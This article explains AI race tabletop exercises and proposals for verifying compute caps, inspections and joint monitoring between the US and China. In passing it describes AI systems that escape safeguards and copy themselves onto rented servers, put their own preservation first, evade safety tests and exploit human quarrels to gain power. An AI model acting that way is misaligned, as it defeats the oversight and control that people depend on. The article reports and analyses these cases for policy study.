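# Inspection offers, compute caps and verification proposals as bargaining moves in AI crisis exercises

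## The exercises and how an offer is made in them

A tabletop exercise is a role-play in which people act as governments, companies or other parties in a crisis. A facilitator describes the situation, the players decide how to act, and the facilitator works out the consequences and describes the new situation. Armed forces have long trained officers with such games, and analysts in the 1960s used them to think through nuclear catastrophe. Since 2017, a few groups of researchers have run exercises about a race, mainly between the United States and China, to build very powerful AI.

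Players in these exercises sometimes try to end the race by offering restraint. The person playing the American president might propose that each country admit the other's inspectors to its data centres, or that neither country train an AI system above an agreed size. The rival can accept, refuse, ignore the proposal, or accept it and cheat. The rival may also decide that the proposal is a trick to buy time. Governments have hardly any experience of bargaining over limits like these, so the exercises are one of the few places to watch people try it. The evidence is thin, however, and consists mostly of facilitators' and players' own accounts of a few dozen games.

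### What the players bargain over

In most of the exercises, players compete to develop artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives a typical definition of AGI as AI systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is a further stage, at which AI is much more capable than the best human experts in every field. Players race because they expect a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain in power for whoever gets there first.

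Building such systems takes compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Developers need it to train AI systems and to run them afterwards, and they measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A compute cap is an agreed limit on the compute used in a single training run or held by a whole country.

A compute cap is useful to one side only if the other side keeps to it too. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) illustrates this with a short imagined future. In the late 2020s, AI systems take over much of AI research, Washington and Beijing each launch a national project, and one advanced system escapes its safeguards and starts copying itself onto rented servers. The two governments agree to limit the size of new training runs, which gives both more time for safety work. Each then needs verification,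 a way to check that the other is keeping to the limit. Verification can take the form of inspection, where one side admits people or instruments to its sites, or joint monitoring, which both sides run or watch continuously. Breaking the agreement, openly or in secret, is called defection.

### Why governments and researchers run them

Some of the exercises happen inside government. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, described one series in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*. From 2022, officials from the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce, among others, met in the White House Situation Room to anticipate American and Chinese moves and play them against each other. The details are classified, so nobody outside knows whether anyone made a restraint offer. In Canada, the Privy Council Office, which serves the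 prime minister, co-hosted a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), which published the resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios*.

The researchers who design these games mostly want to teach and prepare people, and don't claim to make predictions. On its page about *Intelligence Rising*, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge says the game aims to let decision-makers stress-test their assumptions. Rich Girven of RAND, an American policy research organisation, says RAND's goal is preparedness, which means finding out in advance which decisions and capabilities a government would want.

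*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) separates simple decision games from tabletop exercises partly by whether players' decisions have consequences. In a decision game, players answer questions about a prompt, and their answers often don't affect the story. In a tabletop exercise, somebody rules on each action, and the players have to live with the ruling. This difference matters for bargaining because a restraint offer in a decision game is only an opinion, while one made in a tabletop exercise with a rival at the table is a move the rival can respond to.

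Four formats bear on the question, and only some of them have such a rival.

| Format | Who plays | Runs | Who decides outcomes | Is a rival there to answer an offer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Usually 8–12 people in four teams: the US, China and two companies | 43 games, September 2020 to July 2024 | Facilitator, with dice | Yes |
| AI Futures Project exercise | 8–14 people, among them the US, China, an AI company and the AI itself | More than 30, by the organisers' count | Facilitator, with dice where the outcome is uncertain | Yes |
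| RAND's Day After AGI | About a dozen people as senior US officials | 20 in three published reports; 52 by an earlier count of all sessions | Players only recommend; RAND writes the crises | No, China appears in briefings |
| Two-player race experiment | Two anonymous people, each a rival company | One experiment | The number of development steps each player has made | Yes, but the move is a choice between safe and unsafe development |

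### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising has the fullest published rules and record. It began in July 2017 as a free-form role-play among researchers in Oxford and Cambridge, and a structured version followed in 2019. Two teams play states, usually the United States and China. Two others play technology companies, usually an American firm such as Alphabet or Microsoft and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. The organisers can add another company if there are more players. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*.

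If the American team wants China to join it in halting research beyond a certain level, it first proposes this in the turn's negotiation phase, when players can promise each other anything. Each team then commits to two "policy actions", which it words freely, and divides its AI researchers among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen for that turn. The facilitator resolves all the choices at once and tells the players what has happened in the world. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) describes the early version of the exercise, in which players already negotiated each turn before settling on their private and public actions.

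Proposing a formal treaty uses up one of a team's two policy actions, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that this limit makes attention scarce. Restraint is risky because a team that stops work on a dangerous system has to do so before it can see whether its rival stopped in the same turn. Teams can also cheat, since they may keep policy actions or research secret, in which case the facilitator resolves them privately. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, Intelligence Rising's briefing slides for players, requires only one of the two actions to be public, so a team could sign a treaty with the public action and work against it with the hidden one.

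The facilitator largely decides whether a treaty takes effect. Every team has scores for hard power (military force), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and the facilitator uses these scores, dice and judgement to decide what an action achieves. On the briefing slides, a five or a six counts as a success, a one-in-three chance for each die. In a 12-player game in Paris that TIME's reporter watched, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator ruled that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. With an inspection treaty, someone similarly has to decide on the spot what the inspectors would be able to see. In some games the facilitator also asked each signatory in secret whether it was complying, an optional rule known as the defection check.

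Compute caps fit these rules imperfectly. In the version used for the 43 games, a single score for AI research capacity covered researchers, data and compute. A team could propose a limit on compute as a policy action, but the facilitator then had to translate it into that broader score. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later built a separate mechanism for compute at a participant's request. According to the briefing slides, teams must assign all their researchers every turn, either to basic research or to products and capabilities. Restraint in this game therefore mostly means moving researchers to other work, such as safety research, rather than leaving them idle.

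A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops a "transformative" technology. That technology can be AGI, which the game treats as an agent pursuing goals, or a broad collection of AI services that together do as much. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if somebody develops the transformative technology without enough safety work. The winning conditions reward pulling ahead, but the risk that everyone loses gives even the leader a reason to listen to an offer. How strongly each incentive affects a group probably depends on how much its members worry about AI risk before they play.

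Five of the 43 games, with between 20 and 60 participants each, took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, many of whose members take a close interest in AI risk. Existing groups booked the other 38, including think tanks, university courses, student societies, AI companies and two insurers. At least 39 games included some people with expert knowledge of AI or its governance, and in at least ten, more than half the players already worked in the field, so the players were not a cross-section of officials. Three facilitators, who had helped design the game, ran all 43. The count leaves out games that used a newer "policy tree", a set of ready-made governance policies that the designers added in 2023.

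### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The AI Futures Project is a nonprofit forecasting group best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research until superintelligence arrives within months. According to the group's *About Us* page, its exercise starts partway through that scenario, in April 2027. An American company has just built an AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and China has stolen its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, and is running its own copy. The organisers chose this moment because they think it is the last point in the scenario they can predict with any robustness, and because they expect governments to consider extreme moves soon afterwards. Details vary between sessions. For one in Montréal, the listing *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, gives a start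 date of January 2028.

Here individuals play the roles, which in the Montréal session were the US government, the leading AI company's management and its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs. The facilitator, called "Reality", plays the rest of the world, rules on contested actions and rolls dice when an outcome is truly uncertain. The organisers ask players to act as their characters realistically would, given what those characters know and want. So the US government player can make an inspection offer directly to the China player, who has to judge it as China might. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

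In this exercise one player takes the role of the AI, which none of the four teams in Intelligence Rising does. The AI researcher Steven Adler, who played the AI in a game with about a dozen players, began by rolling dice to determine its values. The resulting AI was not malicious but would put its own preservation ahead of the good of humanity. Each round it also became more capable, including at training its successors. A limit on compute in this exercise affects the AI player as well as the two governments, and that player may have good reasons to want the limit to fail.

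The exercises also simulate different lengths of time. In the AI Futures exercise, a turn takes about 30 minutes and covers one to three months, so a four-hour session of eight turns covers two years at most. Intelligence Rising holds an American presidential election every second turn, which makes each turn about two years long, so a game of four to six turns covers roughly eight to twelve years. A treaty signed early in Intelligence Rising can have most of a decade to take effect. In the AI Futures exercise, inspectors who need six months to get started may arrive after the race is over.

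The organisers say they have run the exercise more than 30 times. Outsiders learn about the bargaining largely from individual players' accounts, and one player's account of one game is limited evidence. *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame* proposes an online version in which language models could play the other characters, so a player might make an offer to a model instead of a person.

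### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

RAND's sessions resemble a meeting more than a contest. Throughout the series, participants play the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. Someone playing the National Security Advisor leads the discussion. The group considers courses of action presented as its staff's work, and after two hours it recommends to the president how to respond.

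*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of the Two Moonshots scenario. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided on a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have crossed the threshold to AGI and asks for government support. China is central to the discussion, but it appears only in the written material given to players. A participant may recommend proposing inspections or a mutual slowdown to Beijing, and others may argue over whether Beijing would agree, but nobody has the role of accepting or rejecting the offer.

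The series can therefore show when people in the position of American officials would want to make an offer, and what assumptions about China they would base it on, but not how a rival would respond to it.

Sources differ on the number of runs. Girven counted 52 sessions across nine scenarios, totalling more than 1,400 player hours, which works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page refers to "hundreds" of simulations. Detailed accounts have been published for fewer runs: six of Two Moonshots, four of Robot Insurgency (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), and ten, with 119 participants, of a scenario about the accidental release of a virus that AI had helped to create (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026).

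### A race between two players

The simplest format has two players and no facilitator. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) is a laboratory experiment in this format, with players representing companies rather than states. The experimenters match participants at random and keep their identities private. Both players receive the same instructions and see the same information on their screens. Over several rounds, each player develops a technology in a "safe" or an "unsafe" manner, and whoever has taken the most development steps by the end achieves technological supremacy.

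The general instructions include no inspectors, caps or treaties, so a player can show restraint only by choosing the safe option and hoping that the competitor does the same. The game lasts at least five rounds and ten on average, but the players don't know which round will be the last, so a player who drops restraint may still face the competitor's response. If both knew, each could cheat in the last round without fear of a response, and a player who foresaw this would have less reason to hold back in the round before.

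## What the offers contain: inspections, compute caps and joint monitoring

A player in a tabletop exercise can offer inspections or a compute cap in one sentence, but researchers have written detailed proposals for real ones. These proposals show roughly what each side would give up, how much its rival could see, and how long the arrangements would take to set up.

Most of the drafts deal with chips, which are easier to count than ideas or software. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that developers will probably depend on chips even more as AI systems become more capable. Governments could control where the chips go or redesign the hardware to help with verification.

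### Compute caps

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. Under their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that limits the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, in a training run. It has these thresholds:

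- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, nobody may give further training to an existing model, such as one from before the treaty.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers need permission and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers may train freely.

The cap would immediately stop leading developers in both countries from training models of a size they can already build. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues also list the loss of America's technological lead as a drawback, so the two sides would be giving up different things.

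If a government only promises to stay under a compute cap, its rival has nothing to inspect. The draft therefore requires a developer who plans a run in the monitored band to report its training code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site then have to approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse. A player who offers this kind of cap gives the rival a veto over medium-sized training runs in the player's own country.

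How easily someone could break the cap between two inspections depends on how many chips they have:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation)

Suppose, for illustration, that each chip can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and that training achieves 40% of that speed in practice, a share known as utilisation. A thousand chips then perform 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second and need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten thousand chips need about 3 days. An inspector who comes once a month could visit just before a forbidden run begins and again just after it ends. With 10,000 chips, the operator could fit about ten such runs between visits.

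Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times, 11.7 days for 1,000 chips and 1.2 days for 10,000. They assume 50% utilisation and a less precise number format, which lets chips work faster.

A player could instead propose a limit on how many chips each country holds. On the illustrative figures, the limit would have to be under 1,000 chips to make a training run of 10^24 FLOP take longer than a month. Some data centres already hold more than 100,000, so a limit that strict would end most commercial AI services. Scher and colleagues would let countries keep their chips but require them to put every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in a declared, monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, on the treaty's assumptions, would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

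Even a cap that everyone obeys weakens with time, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, two years after signing, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP at signing. The draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods. Governments would police the ban by interviewing researchers, placing auditors inside high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. This ban is much harder to check than a limit on chips, since a handful of people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

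A training cap also leaves existing models running. Scher and colleagues accept this for the models of 2025, but they write that once AI can automate much of AI development, governments would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. The AI Futures Project's exercise begins after AI has reached that point, so if its American and Chinese players agree only to cap training, thousands of copies of the leading AI could go on doing research.

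### Inspections

The draft treaty's inspection regime begins with a register. Each country has 120 days to declare its sites and list every cluster above the 16-chip limit, including the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. It must update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, since an operator could otherwise report working chips as scrap and use them elsewhere.

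Inspectors then visit the sites, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats such visits as something governments could start immediately, if they let each other in. The host reveals where its computing power is and how much it has, and risks inspectors using their access to spy. In return, the rival learns that the declared chips are where they should be, though it learns little from a count about how they were used the week before.

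The other weakness is undeclared sites. Large ones are hard to hide because they need a lot of land and electricity. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before cooling. Outsiders can already track such sites by satellite. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two data centres, in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, with the milestones their owners had announced. Small clusters can sit in ordinary buildings, and finding them takes sales records, informants and police work. For each cluster size, the table shows when Scher and colleagues expect governments to have registered such clusters and how long one cluster would need to break the cap.

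| Chips in the cluster | On the register by | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP, illustrative figures | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP, Scher and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 29 | 11.7 |
| 100 | Day 100 | 289 | 117 |
| 16 | Year 2 | 1,808 | 731 |

If the search keeps to this timetable, a cluster that starts a forbidden run on the first day will be on the register before the run finishes, though only narrowly for some cluster sizes. But the timetable assumes that governments were already watching clusters of more than 1,000 chips before the treaty took effect. It could also fail if several hidden clusters can train one model together. Ten clusters of 100 chips, if they lost no speed by being apart, would need the same 29 days as a single cluster of 1,000, while the search for clusters of their size runs to day 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International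 Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory onwards because, with distributed training, a search for large secret data centres might find nothing. Smuggling makes chips harder to track, and Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites that aren't on the register, modeled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A government presents its evidence to the treaty's executive council. If the council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

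The council decides by consensus, however, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. A player who offers challenge inspections on these terms keeps the right to refuse each one, and a careful rival would ask about this before agreeing. Inspections could also come too late. If the accuser first uses the treaty's procedure for clearing up doubts, the accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, which is long enough for an operator with 10,000 chips to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

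### Joint monitoring

Joint monitoring would cover the time between inspections. The draft treaty allows for inspectors who stay at the site, tamper-proof cameras, and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. It also allows for devices in the chips themselves, possibly including one that would let the council switch the chips off remotely. The host gives up much more than it does in an inspection, because its rival can monitor its computing around the clock and may have some control over shutting it down. Scher and colleagues would let governments negotiate less intrusive methods for military and intelligence sites, though they admit that other members might find this unfair.

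*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how an operator could show that it is not doing forbidden training. The operator records what every chip does, and a verifier reruns some of the recorded work to check whether it produces the declared results. The two sides then work out whether the unexplained chip hours would be enough for a forbidden run.

The accounts would have to cover nearly all of a site's chip-hours. On the illustrative figures, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, so a run could fit within an unexplained tenth of them. At a site with 100,000 chips, an unexplained 1% would be enough. The rerunning also has to happen in a facility that both governments trust to keep their secrets, and no such facility exists.

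A simpler method limits the connections between chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data about how the model should change, whereas chips that run a finished model mostly send out text. An operator could connect chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The groups could then run finished models for users but couldn't efficiently train a large model together. To confirm this, inspectors need access to the cables but not to any code.

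*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, April 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps compute a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that passes through. An auditor who later becomes suspicious can demand the original data, and the operator can't substitute something harmless without changing the fingerprint. A separate facility, designed to protect privacy, would then examine the data.

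Some of these methods are much closer to use than others:

| Method | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Site declarations and chip registers | Possible now; 120 days to complete in the draft treaty |
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | Possible now, with the host's consent |
| Satellite images | In use, for the size and construction of sites |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Small changes to existing equipment |
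| Secure processors added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version, then time to install it |
| Chips that resist tampering by a government | Two to five years |
| Trusted facility for rerunning work | Not yet built |

The range of two to five years comes from an earlier CNAS report. Scher and colleagues still thought it was right in late 2025 because they knew of no significant progress since that report. Less secure versions might take only months. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has recommended that government and industry set up test sites for the hardware and build a fully verifiable data centre.

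Until the equipment is ready, the draft treaty requires operators to switch off chips when monitors can't tell what the chips are doing. Inspectors then keep checking that they stay off. This needs no new technology. It is hard to tell from a site's electricity use whether its chips are training a model or running one, but it should be easy to tell 10,000 idle chips from 10,000 that are drawing 7 megawatts.

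### The regime in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, combines all three kinds of offer. It is a recommendation written as a story, and people have also played a game based on a similar scenario. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the American president proposes joint regulation of AI, and China agrees, partly because it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie.

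The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips by sending auditors to the few companies and factories that make them. They then trace existing chips, using customer records to find those outside the obvious giant data centres. Nearly all chips, old and new, end up in licensed "whitesites", where each country's auditors can install monitoring equipment and check that nobody has interfered with it.

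The cap in Plan A limits what AI systems can do, and the two countries raise it together over time. Scher and colleagues would also have preferred to limit abilities, but they settled on FLOP because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. A cap on abilities is closer to what the two governments care about, but inspectors can measure less in advance.

The plan has to cover almost all of the world's AI compute. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. A country that owned a million chips and hid the other 1.5% would have 15,000, enough on the illustrative figures to pass 10^24 FLOP in about two days and break the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The plan tolerates this gap because it is meant to prevent a larger danger, an intelligence explosion in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors.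 *Introducing Plan A* calculates that a hidden project of that relative size would need more than a decade to set one off.

A bigger difficulty is time, since *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to get ready. While writing the scenario, the project team found that a deal to pause AI needed verification technology that did not yet exist, so they added an earlier crash programme to build it. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on physical inspection, reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track. Friedman also disputes the claim that the deal would work without trust, since each government would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring hardware and the people who settle disputes. The criticism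 seems right as far as it goes, although Plan A would need only to make cheating unprofitable, not impossible.

### Why a growing stock of chips shortens the warning

Monitoring that is good enough when a pause begins may not be good enough a year later. Gan (2026) argues this in *Agreements Have a Clock*, using a model of two countries, one six months behind the other. Both stop developing more capable AI but keep adding chips. The capability gap between them stays the same during the pause, but the later the follower starts a secret programme, the faster it can close that gap, because it has more chips.

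In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months, and four times as much compute makes research twice as fast. A follower that cheats from the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. This is longer than its six-month lag because most of its earlier progress came from learning what the leader had done, and there is less and less to learn from a leader who has stopped. A follower that begins cheating after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7. If monitors usually take ten months to discover a secret programme, they would discover one begun at the start of the pause before the follower caught up, but not one begun a year later.

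Gan then asks whether two governments would pay for enough monitoring. Each gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a secret programme, and w the number of months in which exposure still comes early enough to respond. The probability of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). A government caught cheating ends up in a race and gets 1.0, so keeping the agreement pays at least as well as cheating if

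m × w ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.38.

When the response time w halves, the countries need twice as much monitoring, m. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more to them than racing, so neither will agree to an m above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. Together, these limits mean the agreement can work only while w is at least 6.9 months. After 18.9 months of pause, the follower's catch-up time falls below that and the agreement stops working. Halving the loss per unit of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, while doubling it means the two countries never agree. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, the agreement stops working at month 10.9 instead of month 18.9.

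These dates depend on payoffs that Gan chose for illustration, so they are not forecasts. The model also treats being overtaken during the freeze as a decisive loss for the leader, although in the example the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage first. Monitoring also deters cheating only if the leader's threat to resume racing is believable. When Gan uses the much higher risk of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a leader that discovers cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower.

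The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. As long as more chips make research faster, a secret programme that starts later will need less time to catch up. An agreement could weaken this effect by limiting the growth in chips as well as their use, and the draft treaty lets its council restrict how many AI chips countries produce each year. Plan A's full pause lasts five years, from 2035 to 2040, so it would need cheaper or better monitoring than Gan's basic example provides.

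### What a player can promise within weeks

A player in the AI Futures Project's exercise may have only weeks between making an offer and needing it to work. That is too little time to design secure chips, and too little to compile a complete register unless the governments had already prepared most of it. A real government therefore probably could not keep a player's promise to run AI systems under a verified training cap in time.

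Stopping training is quicker, because a government can end its declared training runs within days, name its largest data centres and invite the rival's inspectors to stay there. If it also switches the chips off, the inspectors can confirm this with tools they already have. That could cause serious disruption, since companies, hospitals and ministries may depend on the same chips. A government that wanted to keep existing models available could instead slow the links between groups of chips, but technicians would have to do this at every large site, with inspectors present to make sure nobody reversed the change.

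According to *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Plan A also starts with a crude stopgap that the two governments put together in a rush and later develop into a full regime. A player could offer a similar stopgap, shutting down the largest sites for a month or two while both governments compile their registers and start work on the monitoring equipment.

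A short pause also needs less monitoring than a long one. In Gan's model, a side that cheats gains little if the pause ends before it can catch up, and even a follower with as much compute as the leader would need 4.4 months to make up a six-month lag. A short pause doesn't offer this protection when the rivals are level, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheating side ahead, and the other side has to judge how large a lead would be decisive. The AI Futures Project's exercise begins close to that situation because China has stolen a copy of the leading American model.

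## When offers were accepted: the leader's proposal and the rival's fallback

One player later compared two of the AI Futures Project's games they had taken part in. In the first, an American government that feared losing control of AI proposed a pause, and China accepted. In the second, China had that fear but the American government didn't, and the race continued. The player attributed the difference largely to what each country could expect without a deal.

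### The game in which the United States proposed a pause

The first game had a premise similar to Plan A's. The American government was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible.

China made a counterproposal to get better terms and looked for other countries to support it, but even economic partners such as Brazil refused because they were afraid to oppose the United States. The pause went ahead with China in it, and the player credits the pause with the humans' easy win over the AIs.

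A party's fallback is what it expects to get without a deal. Negotiation theorists call this a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The American fallback was to keep racing and probably win, while accepting some risk that AI would take over. China's was to lose the race and run the same risk, so in the player's view, China was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the long-run future.

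### The game in which China wanted a pause

In the second game, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one. It considered both an AI takeover and American dominance through AI unacceptable. The other players, including those representing AI companies, the safety community and Europe, acted roughly as they expected their real counterparts to act.

China could, on its own, take more care over safety than the Americans and put all its resources into closing the gap in compute, but neither gave the United States a reason to stop. The player concluded that if the American government and the leading American company didn't care about the risk of a takeover, China had nothing to offer them.

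The American company, OpenAI, also had a lot to lose from a pause. Its data centres ran about 20% of the world's AIs at the start of the game and more than half at one point. For part of the game, it kept its best model to itself, and that model was far ahead of all the others.

The AIs won this game easily. The person playing them had drawn their goals from a range of good and bad ones, which produced an AI that wanted power but kept to some ethical limits. The American companies missed the problem because their safety tests mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided. By then everyone important had AI advisers, and the AIs used conflicts between people to get what they wanted. The quarrel between the United States and China may well have helped them.

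China also had little time, since the game started only about nine months before superintelligence. Each turn covered one to three months, which left three to nine turns to make an offer, negotiate and start inspections. The 120 days that Scher and colleagues allow for declaring sites would take up nearly half of the nine months.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, agreed that China's position was difficult but thought it could have played more aggressively. Kokotajlo wanted to run the game again to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early on. Starting earlier would leave more time for inspections, but it wouldn't by itself make the United States want a deal. China would also have to convince the American player that racing was dangerous, or find a way to give the United States more to lose by racing.

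Two games with different premises illustrate this argument but don't test it. The first game made the American government both more worried and more competent, and either change could have produced the pause. The United States was ahead in both games, so neither shows how a leading China would treat an American offer. The player also followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard at a meeting but not reveal who said it. Readers therefore can't tell whether the same people played the two governments each time, or how well they played. A proper test would change only which government was worried and repeat each version several times.

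### What each side would settle for

A simple example shows why the leader's opinion might matter so much. Suppose the future is worth 100 in total, and racing destroys all of it with a probability of 0.3. If that doesn't happen, the United States gets 80% and China gets 20%. The fallbacks are:

United States: 0.7 × 80 = 56

China: 0.7 × 20 = 14

Now suppose that a verified pause would preserve 90, with the other 10 lost to delay and monitoring. The two fallbacks add up to only 70, so there is room for a deal. Any split of the 90 that gives the United States between 56 and 76, and China the remaining 14 to 34, would leave both at least as well off as racing. The set of deals that both sides prefer to their fallbacks is called the bargaining range.

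The range does not determine how the two would divide the extra 20. In the first game, China tried to get more of it with its counterproposal. When Brazil and others refused to help, China had no way to improve the terms, but a poor deal was still better than its fallback.

When both governments see the same risk, the size of the American lead affects only who gets what. If the United States expected to win 95% of the future instead of 80%, the fallbacks would be 66.5 and 3.5, which still add up to 70. The lead matters much more when the governments disagree about the risk. The table shows what happens if a government believes the risk is 30% or sees no risk.

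| Who sees a 30% risk in racing | US needs at least | China needs at least | Left over from a deal worth 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments | 56 | 14 | 20 |
| Only the United States | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Only China | 80 | 14 | −4 |
| Neither | 80 | 20 | −10 |

The second row resembles the first game and the third row resembles Optimal China. If only one side sees danger, a deal is possible only when that side is the leader. The leader's opinion matters more because the leader expects to win four times as much as the rival by racing, so the same risk lowers the value of its fallback by four times as much.

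The American government wouldn't need to be very worried for a deal to be possible. If China believes the risk is 30%, the United States only has to believe it is 5%, because its fallback is then worth 76, which leaves 14 for China. If the United States sees no risk, China has to believe the risk is at least 50% and settle for 10.

China may also want more than its fallback, for reasons of security or pride. Suppose it insists on 30. An American government that saw a 30% risk could agree, since it would keep 60 and needs only 56. One that saw no risk would demand at least 80. Even if the pause preserved the full 100, that would leave only 20 for China, which would refuse.

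The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, makes a similar argument without the numbers. It says that if an American race to AGI might kill everyone, including all Americans, the United States may do better to seek global limits. The institute admits that some people will consider permanent Chinese dominance the greater danger. Someone with that view would count every point that a deal gives to China as a large loss, and the bargaining range would shrink or disappear.

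A government could also want a deal because it dislikes gambling. LawAI, a legal research institute, compares the AI race to a footrace with a huge prize for the winner and a severe penalty for the loser. A runner who is 9.5 miles ahead should keep running, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call off the race. The 80% in the example could be a chance of winning everything instead of a certain share. A cautious American government might then accept a guaranteed 65 or 70 even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. On this reasoning, a deal becomes easier as the rivals draw level, but even a little cheating could then put one side ahead, as the previous section explained.

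These calculations use each government's beliefs about the risk, which may be wrong. In Optimal China, an American government that relied on its companies' safety tests would have underestimated the risk of racing. Evidence that raised the American estimate of that risk from zero to 5% could have helped a worried China more than making a better offer.

Kokotajlo thinks the leader has good reason to worry. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident, and a president can't easily use them to become a dictator at home. Kokotajlo thinks AIs built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on their makers, and that superintelligence would be very useful for seizing power inside a country. If that is right, the United States has more reason to limit its own AI than it had to limit its own nuclear weapons.

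### Threats from the weaker side

A rival that can't persuade the leader might threaten it instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes a short story about this. In early 2026, an American company working with its government builds an AI that can do almost any remote job. The United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips, and no other country manages to steal the system. China fears that the Americans will use it to set off an intelligence explosion, and threatens war if they continue.

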